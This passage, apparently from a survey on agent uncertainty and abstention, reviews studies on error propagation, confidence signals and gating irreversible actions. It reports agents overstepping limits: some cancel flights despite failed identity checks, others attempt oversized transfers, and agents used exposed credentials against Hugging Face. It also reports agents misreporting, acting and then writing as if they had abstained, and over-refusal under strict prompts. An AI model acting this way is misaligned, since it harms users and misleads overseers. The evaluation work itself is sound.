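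Agents also correct many of their own errors. After a badly worded search, an agent usually searches again rather than failing the task. If the agent in the example corrected 70% of its own errors, it would succeed 89% of the time without a signal and 93% with one, so the signal would add about 4 percentage points instead of 12.

Other errors are harder to recover from because the agent writes them into its history. Suppose two films from the 1960s share a title, and the agent guesses which one the user means. If it records "the film is the 1964 version", it will treat the guess as a fact in later steps. If the guess is wrong, the agent can then search competently and still return the director of a film the user didn't ask about.

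### How a model's own mistakes affect its later steps

Sinha and colleagues tested whether seeing earlier mistakes makes a model more likely to make new ones. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

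The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and using larger models did not reduce it.

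Self-conditioning makes no difference in the p^n model, where the first error ruins the run, but it matters in systems that can recover, including those that use abstention to get help. If a harness repairs a flagged step but leaves the wrong entry in the history, that entry may cause further errors. The experiment supports replacing the entry, although it didn't test repairs during a run.

Self-conditioning did not appear in recent models that reason before they answer. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Among 2025 models, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. The effect is therefore likely to matter most in systems that save time and money by using small models, or larger ones with reasoning switched off.

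### Errors that pass between agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, so one agent's guess can become another's starting point. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures the effect with an error amplification factor:

amplification = error rate of the multi-agent system / error rate of a single agent

If the system fails on 30% of tasks and a single agent on 20%, the factor is 1.5. A factor below 1 means working together removes more errors than it adds.

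*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on error amplification for agents that work on separate parts of a task without checking one another. If any wrong part spoils the result, the combined error rate can't exceed one agent's error rate multiplied by the number of agents. If five agents each fail independently 2% of the time, the combined result is wrong 9.6% of the time, 4.8 times as often as one agent's part. A coordinator that detects and corrects half of the errors would reduce this to 4.9%, about 2.5 times one agent's error rate.

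This limit compares five parts with one. A single agent that did all five parts in turn would also fail 9.6% of the time, so the amplification here comes from the task's length, not from using several agents. The definition in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* avoids this problem if the single-agent and multi-agent systems both attempt the whole task.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also cites measured factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. If these are ratios of error rates, 17.2 is possible only if the single agent fails on less than 6% of tasks, because no error rate can exceed 100%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also defines a factor for the extra work that coordination failures cause, and that definition makes a large number easier to explain. The direction of the result is plausible, but a builder should not expect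 independent agents to make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

Abstention can help a coordinator detect errors. The coordinator can act immediately when an agent reports that it lacks information or that the request belongs elsewhere, as happened in the Shopify assistant. If the agent returns a confident guess instead, the coordinator has to inspect the result to find the mistake.

### Measuring inherited uncertainty

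A signal read at one step can miss doubt that arose earlier. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each decision into an intrinsic part, which arises at that step, and an inherited part, which comes from earlier decisions:

H(decision) = H(decision | earlier decisions) + I(decision; earlier decisions)

H is entropy, as before. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about the current one. In the example of the two films, suppose the agent considers them equally likely and picks one at random. The chosen film's page names the director clearly, so the entropy of the agent's answer after the pick is 0. Before the pick, two directors were equally likely, which gives an entropy of 0.69. All of the uncertainty is inherited from the choice of film, and a signal computed only from the last step would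 show none.

Computing the inherited part exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp estimates it from samples:

1. At each step, the model proposes ten possible decisions.
2. The system follows one of them and continues in the same way to the end of the task.
3. It compares the decision it followed with the other nine from that step. If they closely resemble it, the next step inherits little uncertainty. If they differ widely, the next step inherits a lot.
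4. It repeats the whole process ten times, adds the intrinsic and inherited parts, and adjusts the total for the number of steps.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp on five models from 2025 and earlier. On Linux operating system tasks, its AUROC for predicting success averaged 0.771, against 0.748 for the best simpler signal, the average entropy of the individual steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 5.3 points on average. This drop overstates the benefit of including the inherited part, because the remaining part did worse than the simple average of step entropies.

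The estimated inherited part was larger than the intrinsic part after the first few steps, partly because the method adds another earlier decision to the sum at each step. UProp needs about 100 sampled decisions for each step of a task and ten complete runs of the task. An agent that sends emails or makes bookings can't repeat its task like this outside a simulation.

### Using doubt to correct the next action

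Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use doubt to change what an agent does during a run. Their system, AUQ, requires no training. In its forward part, the agent states a confidence from 0 to 1 with each action and explains its doubts, and both remain in the history for later steps to read. The corrective part starts when the confidence falls below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1. The harness holds back the action and asks the model to address the doubts it has just described. The model proposes three replacements, each with a confidence, and the harness scores every distinct action:

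score = sum of the confidences of the proposals that agree on it / 3

If two of three proposals are to open a drawer, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is to go to a shelf, with a confidence of 0.95, then opening the drawer scores 0.57 and going to the shelf scores 0.32. The harness ranks the drawer first, but 0.57 is still below the threshold, so an agent that has been working from only its recent history loads the full history and reflects again.

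The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks described earlier, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Agreement among several samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Forward part only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Corrective part only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both parts | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Recording doubts in the history helped only slightly by itself, and most of the gain came from acting on them. Comparing several samples without using doubt as a trigger was enough to get more than half of the total gain.

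On ALFWorld, AUQ turned failure into success on 14.3% of tasks and success into failure on 3.6%. The paper describes these figures as shares of the plain agent's failures and successes, but they match the 10.7-point gain only as shares of all tasks. If they are shares of all tasks, AUQ corrected about 39% of the plain agent's failures and reversed about 6% of its successes.

Reflection also raised the agent's confidence, often by more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. In some failed runs, reflection had led the model to accept a bad plan. A harness that prompts a model to reconsider until its confidence passes a threshold may therefore make the model more confident in a mistake. New evidence, such as a search result or a test of the code, would be a better reason to continue.

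### Passing on the alternatives as well as a score

A confidence score shows how much to doubt an answer but not what else the answer might be. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should also pass on the alternatives, so that later evidence can change which one is favoured. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that the director is Ilse Brandt, 30% that it is Karl Weiss and 10% that it is someone else. If it passes on only "Brandt, 60%", the next agent has no record that Weiss was a serious candidate. If it passes on all three and the next agent finds a page that favours Weiss by a factor of four, the weights become 0.6, 1.2 and 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these are 32%, 63% and 5%, so the answer changes to Weiss.

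For each candidate, LProp stores a weight and a compact numerical summary of the model's hidden state, because a written account of every alternative would grow longer with each step. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network estimates how far to raise or lower each weight. LProp can also mix in the probabilities the model would give from the new evidence alone.

Shi and colleagues tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four question sets. One agent saw private evidence and passed on its conclusions, and a second agent revised those conclusions as it received more evidence. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, from 0.62 to 0.85. Its answers scored 0.3 to 12.1 points higher than those of the best rival, and on average it used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ and 71% fewer than UProp.

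These comparisons favour LProp in two ways. It learned from questions with known answers in each set, while AUQ and UProp use no such training. AUQ also depends on stated confidence, which is often a weak signal in small models. With Mistral, AUQ's AUROC was only 0.37 to 0.42 on three of the four sets.

In a separate test, LProp corrected more inherited errors when it passed on the hidden-state summaries than when it passed on only the candidates' probabilities or a 128-token text summary. This supports passing on more than probabilities. The test doesn't isolate the benefit of naming alternatives, because the version with probabilities also included several candidates. LProp needs access to hidden states, and a builder must retrain its components after changing the model. With a rented model, the practical substitute is a short written list of alternatives, which the test suggests will work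 less well.

### How early a signal can predict failure

Interrupting a run is useful only if the signal can identify trouble before the run ends. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this on research tasks that required agents to search the web and read pages. They used five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6. The tasks came from two sets of questions whose answers are hard to find online, one in English and one in Chinese, and a third set of expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent could make up to 80 tool calls and stated its confidence at every step.

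At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Trained classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone, and asking for confidence in two other ways produced the same pattern.

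Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching. An agent often drops one line of search and starts another, so its confidence in the first is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is right. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% when it found the right man.

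On the English web questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence was almost unrelated to success in the five steps before the last switch and became more informative in the five steps after it. That fits the explanation, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, so the comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

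The timing of a check matters because it affects how many runs the check would interrupt. On average, 62% of runs failed. The table applies the reported error-detection rates to 100 runs, where the harness flags a run if confidence is below the threshold.

| Time of check | Threshold | Failing runs flagged, out of 62 | Successful runs flagged, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 38 | 18 |
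| Halfway | 0.9 | 60 | 33 |
| End | 0.8 | 29 | 2 |
| End | 0.9 | 47 | 6 |

A harness that stopped every flagged run at the halfway point would lose 18 or 33 of the 38 successes. At the end of a run, a threshold of 0.9 flags three quarters of the failures and only six correct answers.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using confidence. AUQ makes the agent reflect during the run when its confidence falls below a threshold, which was set at 0.8. The other method restarted the task when the final confidence was below 0.9 and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models tested and on all three question sets. AUQ's threshold may have put it at a disadvantage, because the agents' confidence averaged only 0.77 halfway through the run, so reflection would have started very often.

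### Why the results differ between tasks

Intermediate confidence was more useful on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Across the three models tested, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files and settings, so an early mistake limits what the agent can do later. Agents also switched paths less often on these tasks. The same reasoning may explain why AUQ helped on ALFWorld, where moving an object changes what the agent can do next.

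Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, found even weaker signals in some systems. They first tested Qwen3.5-27B on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The model's stated confidence covered whole runs, but its AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance. The probability of the model's text had AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.30, well below chance, so the model tended to write more predictable text when it failed. Reversing this signal would have given AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.70.

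Their own method, RUPA, links each step to earlier ones on which it seems to depend and passes uncertainty along the links. A repeated action or an error message from a tool counts for more than the mere fact that one step came after another. The risk at a step is

risk = uncertainty at this step + uncertainty passed on from linked steps

RUPA had the highest average AUROC for all six models tested across customer service, Terminal-Bench and GAIA (a set of general research tasks). It beat the best rival by only 1 to 5 points, while the choice of model mattered much more. RUPA averaged 0.58 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.86 for Gemma 4 31B. Ordinary token entropy scored 0.49 and 0.81 for the same models, so a standard signal can be useless for one model and good for another.

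The main comparison leaves out stated confidence, which was the best signal in the study of research tasks. RUPA's AUROC was 0.59 with Qwen3.5-27B on Terminal-Bench, while Li and colleagues report 0.85 for the same model's stated confidence at the end of a run. The two studies may have run the agent differently, but a builder should try stated confidence first because it is simpler.

Ma and colleagues also used RUPA to choose among several proposed actions at each step. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 10.5% with random choice to 21.3%. MiniMax-M2.7's rose from 22.5% to 27.0%, or about four more tasks. A signal that poorly predicts whether a whole run will succeed may still help an agent choose its next action, because that choice only requires comparing the options.

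### Where to place the checks

For research that only reads pages, the evidence best supports checking confidence at the end of the run. A low score can then trigger a fresh attempt, since the failed one has changed nothing outside the system. During the run, the harness can detect problems without a confidence score, such as repeated searches, useless results or tool errors. In the failed runs that Ma and colleagues examined, the step with the highest risk usually repeated earlier actions. That analysis covered only failed runs, so a builder should check how often successful runs also repeat actions before setting a limit on repetition.

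Tasks that change files or records need earlier checks, because restarting may not undo the damage. The end of a stage is a natural place for a check, before other steps or agents build on the result. Suppose the harness checks the 20-step run after every five steps instead of after every step. Each five-step stage has a 9.6% chance of containing an error. If the check again catches half of the faulty stages, help repairs 80% of those, and the check flags 5% of the sound stages, the run still succeeds 79% of the time. But the harness interrupts the run an average of only about 0.4 times instead of 1.2, and about half of the flags mark real errors instead of one in six.

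This advantage depends on the check working as well on five steps as on one, which is realistic when a program can test a stage's result, for instance by running the agent's code. Each repair may also mean redoing five steps, so stages should be shorter where repeating work takes a lot of time or compute. If the harness saves a copy of the files after each stage that passes its check, it can return to that point without restarting the task. An irreversible action needs its own check immediately beforehand, however confident the agent is.

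The history should separate guesses from facts at each of these points. For the two films, the agent could record "probably the 1964 film; the 1967 film also fits; confirm before naming the director". If a later page rules out the 1964 film, the agent can switch to the 1967 film, and the harness should replace the old entry so that the agent doesn't treat it as a fact in later steps.

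## Stopping or asking a person before an action that cannot be undone

Unlike an agent that only reads web pages, one that cancels bookings, sends emails or moves money often can't discard a failed attempt and start again. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no window seat, and tells the traveller that it couldn't make the new booking. The message is true, but the traveller now has no outbound flight. If the agent had looked for the seat first, it could have stopped before cancelling the original booking.

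*AgentAbstain* opens by contrasting a model that answers questions with an agent. The model can use the question and its own confidence to decide whether to abstain. An agent may find a reason to stop only after several tool calls, and it has to find it before making a harmful call, because abstaining afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change to the request, the tools or the data. The agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that the approved version of a policy document is from 2024, then write a briefing from it. In the task where it should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

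In 131 pairs, the user wants the agent to take an action that changes something, such as sending an email. A program checks the log of tool calls for the action, and a model (GPT-5.4) judges whether the agent's final message declines or asks for clarification. To pass the version where it should stop, the agent must withhold the action and either decline or ask for clarification in its final message. In the other 132 pairs, the user just wants a report, so the result depends only on GPT-5.4's judgment.

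Each pair has one version where the agent should act and one where it should stop, and paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets one version of every pair wrong, so it scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability a passes a pair with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so small differences between models mean little. The table shows the 17 models' average result in each scenario. In the first five scenarios, the agent can see the problem before it calls any tool.

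| Scenario | Example | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% | 69% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% | 53% |
| Conflicting constraints | Book the same cabin class and a different one | 33% | 69% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary to a company channel | 36% | 53% |
| Insufficient tools | Convert a file to a format that no tool can write | 67% | 97% |
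| Tool failure | A required check returns only errors | 56% | 76% |
| Conflicting evidence | The file and the registry give different years | 28% | 40% |
| Emergent risk | The document turns out to be under embargo | 55% | 74% |

The models did about as well when the problem emerged during the task (46% on average) as when it was visible from the start (45%). The kind of problem mattered more. A missing tool or an error message is hard to overlook, while two records that disagree look normal until the agent compares them. In one task, location data put a pedestrian in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. In the runs the researchers describe, no model questioned this. Some called a verification tool that checked only the timestamps, then reported full confidence.

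### Ability to do a task and ability to stop

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have stopped. If the two results were unrelated, the models would pass both tasks in a pair 47.6% of the time. On average, they passed both 45.7% of the time. Within each model, the correlation between passing one task in a pair and passing the other averaged −0.10.

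That correlation doesn't rule out a shared ability. A model inclined to refuse a particular task will pass the version it should stop and fail the version it should do, which lowers the correlation. A better analysis separates how well each model distinguishes the two versions from how readily it acts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished them about equally well, but GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to act. It passed 87% of the tasks it should have done and 61% of those it should have stopped, while Opus passed 76% and 79%.

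*AgentAbstain* concludes that making models better at tasks will not by itself teach them when to stop. The evidence for this is mixed. DeepSeek's newer model acted correctly more often than its predecessor but abstained correctly less often. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained correctly 22 points more often than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, though the two acted correctly about equally often. The benchmark also measures ability narrowly, by checking whether the agent took the required action and not how well it did the whole task.

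The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something. On tasks they should have stopped, they declined 63% of the time when the task involved a change and 62% when it involved only a report.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* proposes "quitting" as a safety measure, in which an agent withdraws from situations where it lacks confidence. A prompt can encourage this. In the study with paired tasks, researchers added one of two clauses to the instructions of three models. The mild clause allowed the model to ask or decline if something was unclear. The strong clause required it to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and not to proceed if a check failed.

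| Model and clause | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, none | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, none | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
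| Claude Opus 4.7, mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

With the strong clause, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than every model in the main test. The researchers wrote that clause knowing what the benchmark contained, so the mild clause better indicates what an ordinary builder could achieve. Both clauses made Opus worse overall, because it already stopped often enough without them and began refusing tasks it should have done.

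### Seeing the problem and going ahead anyway

In 2.6% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent acted and then wrote as if it had abstained. This is the most misleading failure, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it more often, in 10.1% and 8.6% of the tasks that involved a change. Overall, the agent far more commonly went ahead without any sign of doubt (19.7% of runs) or held back without telling the user why (17.8%) than it misreported what it had done.

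Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The contradiction was in the original request, so these models could have avoided the damage by reading it carefully. In scenarios where only a tool could reveal the problem, agents acted before the evidence appeared in just 3% of failed runs. In 23% they never came across the evidence, and in 74% they received it in a tool result and went ahead.

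The researchers interpret that 74% as a failure to comply rather than a failure to notice. But a model can receive two conflicting records without noticing the conflict, as the location data showed. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested recognition separately. They altered command-line tasks to make them impossible, for instance by asking for eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks. The full test also required it to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason, and it passed in only 26.

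In the other 28 tasks, the agent identified the problem but still responded wrongly by this standard. Some of these responses may have been nearly correct, such as explaining the obstacle but skipping the formal step. The same gap between recognising a problem and responding correctly has appeared outside benchmarks. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

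They also found that late obstacles were harder than early ones, unlike in the paired benchmark. With a harness tuned for both stopping and finishing tasks, the agent handled 44% of the obstacles that emerged during command-line tasks and at least 65% of those visible earlier. Only nine of the 64 tasks had a late obstacle, so that difference is uncertain. The pattern was similar in a simulated shop's customer-service tasks, where the rates were 24% for late obstacles and 67% to 68% for earlier ones.

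Chen and colleagues used an automated search to improve the agent's prompts and control software without retraining the model. When the search rewarded only correct abstention, the score on the command-line tasks used for tuning rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. On new shop tasks, an agent tuned the same way abstained correctly no more often than before (25.0%), and the share of feasible tasks it completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. Rewarding completed tasks as well avoided that loss, but correct abstentions rose only from eight to ten out of 32. Builders who tune an agent to stop should therefore test it on new tasks, both ones where it should stop and ones it can complete.

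Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Abstention*, study whether and how quickly agents stop. According to *AgentAbstain*, they adapted online shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks so that some became impossible, either because of the request or because something was missing from the environment. In the paired benchmark, agents that stopped correctly made only 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls on average after the evidence appeared, depending on the model. If an agent has access to irreversible tools, even one extra call could cause harm.

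### Whether the decision survives a second look

A user may push back when an agent declines, and a harness may ask the agent to reconsider before it acts. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the agent one neutral prompt to reconsider. They measure the net effect as

P(wrong judgment becomes right) − P(right judgment becomes wrong)

In the shop tasks, the prompt corrected 57.9% of wrong judgments about whether the task was feasible and made 2.5% of right ones wrong, for a net effect of 55.4 points. If an agent starts with 80 right judgments out of 100, the prompt would correct about 12 of the 20 wrong ones and make two of the 80 right ones wrong, leaving about 90 right.

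The command-line results were less encouraging. Of the runs in which the agent had abandoned the task, 13.1% failed the test after the prompt, and none of the other runs improved. But the test after the prompt was stricter than the one before it, so some of the runs that failed may already have had the wrong reason before the prompt.

The researchers had already used these tasks to tune the harness, and the agent could gather new evidence after the prompt. A single neutral prompt also puts much less pressure on an agent than an insistent user does. Still, the shop results support a brief review before an important action. In that review, the agent should check whether the evidence justifies the action, because reflecting until it is confident can entrench a bad plan, as happened with AUQ.

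### Retrying, switching or stopping after a tool fails

An error message is a clear reason to pause, but it doesn't always justify giving up. In one example from *Bench2Robust* (2026), a service rejected a request because it had received too many, and the trained agent succeeded by repeating the call. In another, a tool reported an unknown field, and the agent got the information through a different tool. The untrained model failed the second task after two calls, the first of which returned a malformed response. *AgentAbstain* treats a tool failure as a reason to abstain only when no other tool can safely do the job.

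What agents do after an error depends heavily on the software around them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) recorded the next step after a failed call in three systems:

| System | Called the same tool | Called another tool | Finished without another call |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPBench | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 33% | 49% |

The figures describe only what happened next, so calling another tool doesn't necessarily mean that the agent found a good substitute.

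Unlike a repeated search, which does little harm, a repeated payment can charge the customer twice, because the first payment may have gone through even if no reply arrived before the timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that checks the state of the outside system before allowing a retry, and found that it made agents more reliable. For example, if a request to cancel a flight timed out, the wrapper would look up the booking before sending the request again.

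Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that makes them treat a repeated request as the same request. If the agent sends the same key again, a retry is safe even if the first call succeeded. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that the label on a second, irrelevant key could affect whether a model reused the right one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, made no mistakes, and the tests covered only four synthetic tasks. A harness can remove the choice from the model by storing the key and attaching it to every retry.

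Retries also can't make up for a bad first choice when the action is irreversible. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) estimated an upper bound on how reliably an agent picked a suitable tool from a list that included distracting ones. The bound rose from 0.50 with no retry to 0.57 with one, and to 0.70 with two retries that showed the agent what had gone wrong. For destructive tasks, the paper counts only the first attempt, because a retry can't undo harm such as a leaked password.

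### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, which lets a designer choose a success rate and makes a robot ask for help often enough to reach it. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The instruction fits both, but the metal bowl could start a fire. KnowNo handles the choice in four steps:

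1. A language model proposes four actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each label.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier cases with known answers. For each of N such cases, the system computes a score:

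score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right option

If the designer accepts a failure rate of ε, the system sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The threshold is 1 minus that score.

Suppose there are nine earlier cases and the designer accepts failure 20% of the time, so k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. In those cases, the model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15. The eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, which makes the threshold 0.35. If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, both meet the threshold and the robot asks a person. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl meets the threshold and the robot goes ahead.

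The method works because the score of a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, and if it is, the right option passes the threshold. The robot then either carries out the right action or shows it to a person, who the method assumes will choose correctly.

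This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of earlier cases. To make the target hold for 99% of such sets, Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold. For tasks with several steps, they scored each earlier task by the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. They report that KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

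The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, more options pass the threshold, so the robot asks more often and takes up more of the person's time. A model that gave all five options the same probability in every case would make the robot ask every time.

The guaranteed success rate holds only if new cases come from the same source as the earlier ones, and that assumption often fails after deployment. An AI travel agent's confidence threshold might be set using data from ordinary weeks, when nearly every cancelled flight had a replacement. During a strike, the model may assign its plans the same confidence but be wrong far more often, so the guarantee no longer applies. A new model, tool or group of users can have the same effect.

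The guarantee also does not distinguish between minor and serious failures. A 5% failure rate may be acceptable for tidying a kitchen but not for bank transfers, so a builder should calibrate each kind of action separately. Stricter targets need more data. With a permitted failure rate of 1%, k exceeds N if there are fewer than 99 earlier cases, and the system has to ask every time.

### Why the harness should control the gate

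Telling an agent to verify something before it acts doesn't guarantee that it will. In one task from *AgentAbstain*, the instructions forbade a cancellation unless a check of the traveller's identity succeeded, and the checking tool returned only errors. Of the seven models the paper describes, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped, and the other five cancelled anyway. GPT-5.5 tried the check five times and then cancelled. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool and instead did its own check against the user's account record.

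In another task, three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account that held less than $5,000. The transfers failed only because the bank simulation rejected them for lack of funds.

A harness can block irreversible tool calls itself. According to *AgentAbstain*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a checkpoint that stops a tool call when the request is incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The checkpoint then sends the case for clarification, a limited further check or a handover.

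The gate should involve a person more often when the possible damage is greater, as in the earlier handover rule. If a wrong cancellation does $400 of damage, an interruption costs $4 and the person's answer is reliable, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1%. Few confidence signals can distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. The harness should therefore require confirmation for the most damaging actions, however confident the model is, and use the abstention signal for actions where an error does less damage.

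A person who gets mostly needless approval requests may start approving them without reading. Half of the benchmark's tasks call for stopping, but the share is probably far smaller in ordinary use. Suppose it is 100 of 2,000 tasks. At the benchmark's rates for Claude Opus 4.7 without an added clause, the agent would stop correctly on about 79 of those 100 tasks and needlessly on about 357 of the other 1,900. With the strong clause, it would stop correctly on about 93 and needlessly on about 773, which is about 30 extra needless stops for each additional correct one.

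### A procedure for irreversible actions

1. Sort the tools into those that only read, those whose effects the system can undo, and those whose effects it can't. Treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible.
2. Make the agent finish its read-only checks first. Before it cancels a flight, it should find a replacement seat, its price and the cancellation terms. If the airline can hold the new seat, the agent should secure it before giving up the old one.
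3. Hold every irreversible call at a gate in the harness. A program should confirm from the log that each required check succeeded, that names and amounts match the request or a tool result, and that the amount is within a fixed limit. The agent's own statement that it has checked doesn't count.
4. Use a separate model call to look for contradictions between the request and the evidence, and for details that the agent has assumed. If it finds a gap that a read-only tool could fill, return to step 2.
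5. Ask the person if a gap remains or if the action is damaging enough to need confirmation every time. State what the agent is about to do, what nobody can reverse afterwards, and which options remain. For example: "The next flight has only aisle seats. Should I book one and cancel your current flight, or keep your current flight?"
6. Limit the number of questions per task, and combine those that the agent can foresee into one message. If the agent reaches the limit or gets no reply, it should leave the irreversible action undone, finish whatever is safe, and report what is outstanding. Silence must never count as approval.
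7. If an approved call times out, check whether it took effect before trying again, and reuse the same idempotency key if the service accepts one.
8. Record how often the person's answer changes the action. If answers almost never change a certain kind of low-damage action, relax the gate for it. If people later reverse actions that passed without a question, tighten it.

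## Testing whether the abstaining model does better than the guessing one

To compare abstaining and guessing fairly, researchers need to test two versions of one model that differ only in how readily they say "I don't know", using the same questions, tools, budget and harness. They can create these versions by retraining one starting model with different rewards for abstaining. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing that reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

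Each version then answers the questions in four settings:

- **No tools:** the model answers or abstains.
- **Optional search:** the model decides whether to search.
- **Forced search:** the harness searches on every question.
- **Escalation:** the harness passes a fixed number of questions to a larger model. It picks those on which the model abstains or, if the model never abstains, picks at random.

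The table shows invented results for 1,000 questions. Both versions have learned the answers to 500, neither has learned the answers to another 400, and the last 100 have no answer. The guessing version answers everything and gets 10% of those 400 right. The abstaining version flags 80% of those 400 and of the 100 unanswerable questions, and it mistakenly flags 10% of the first 500.

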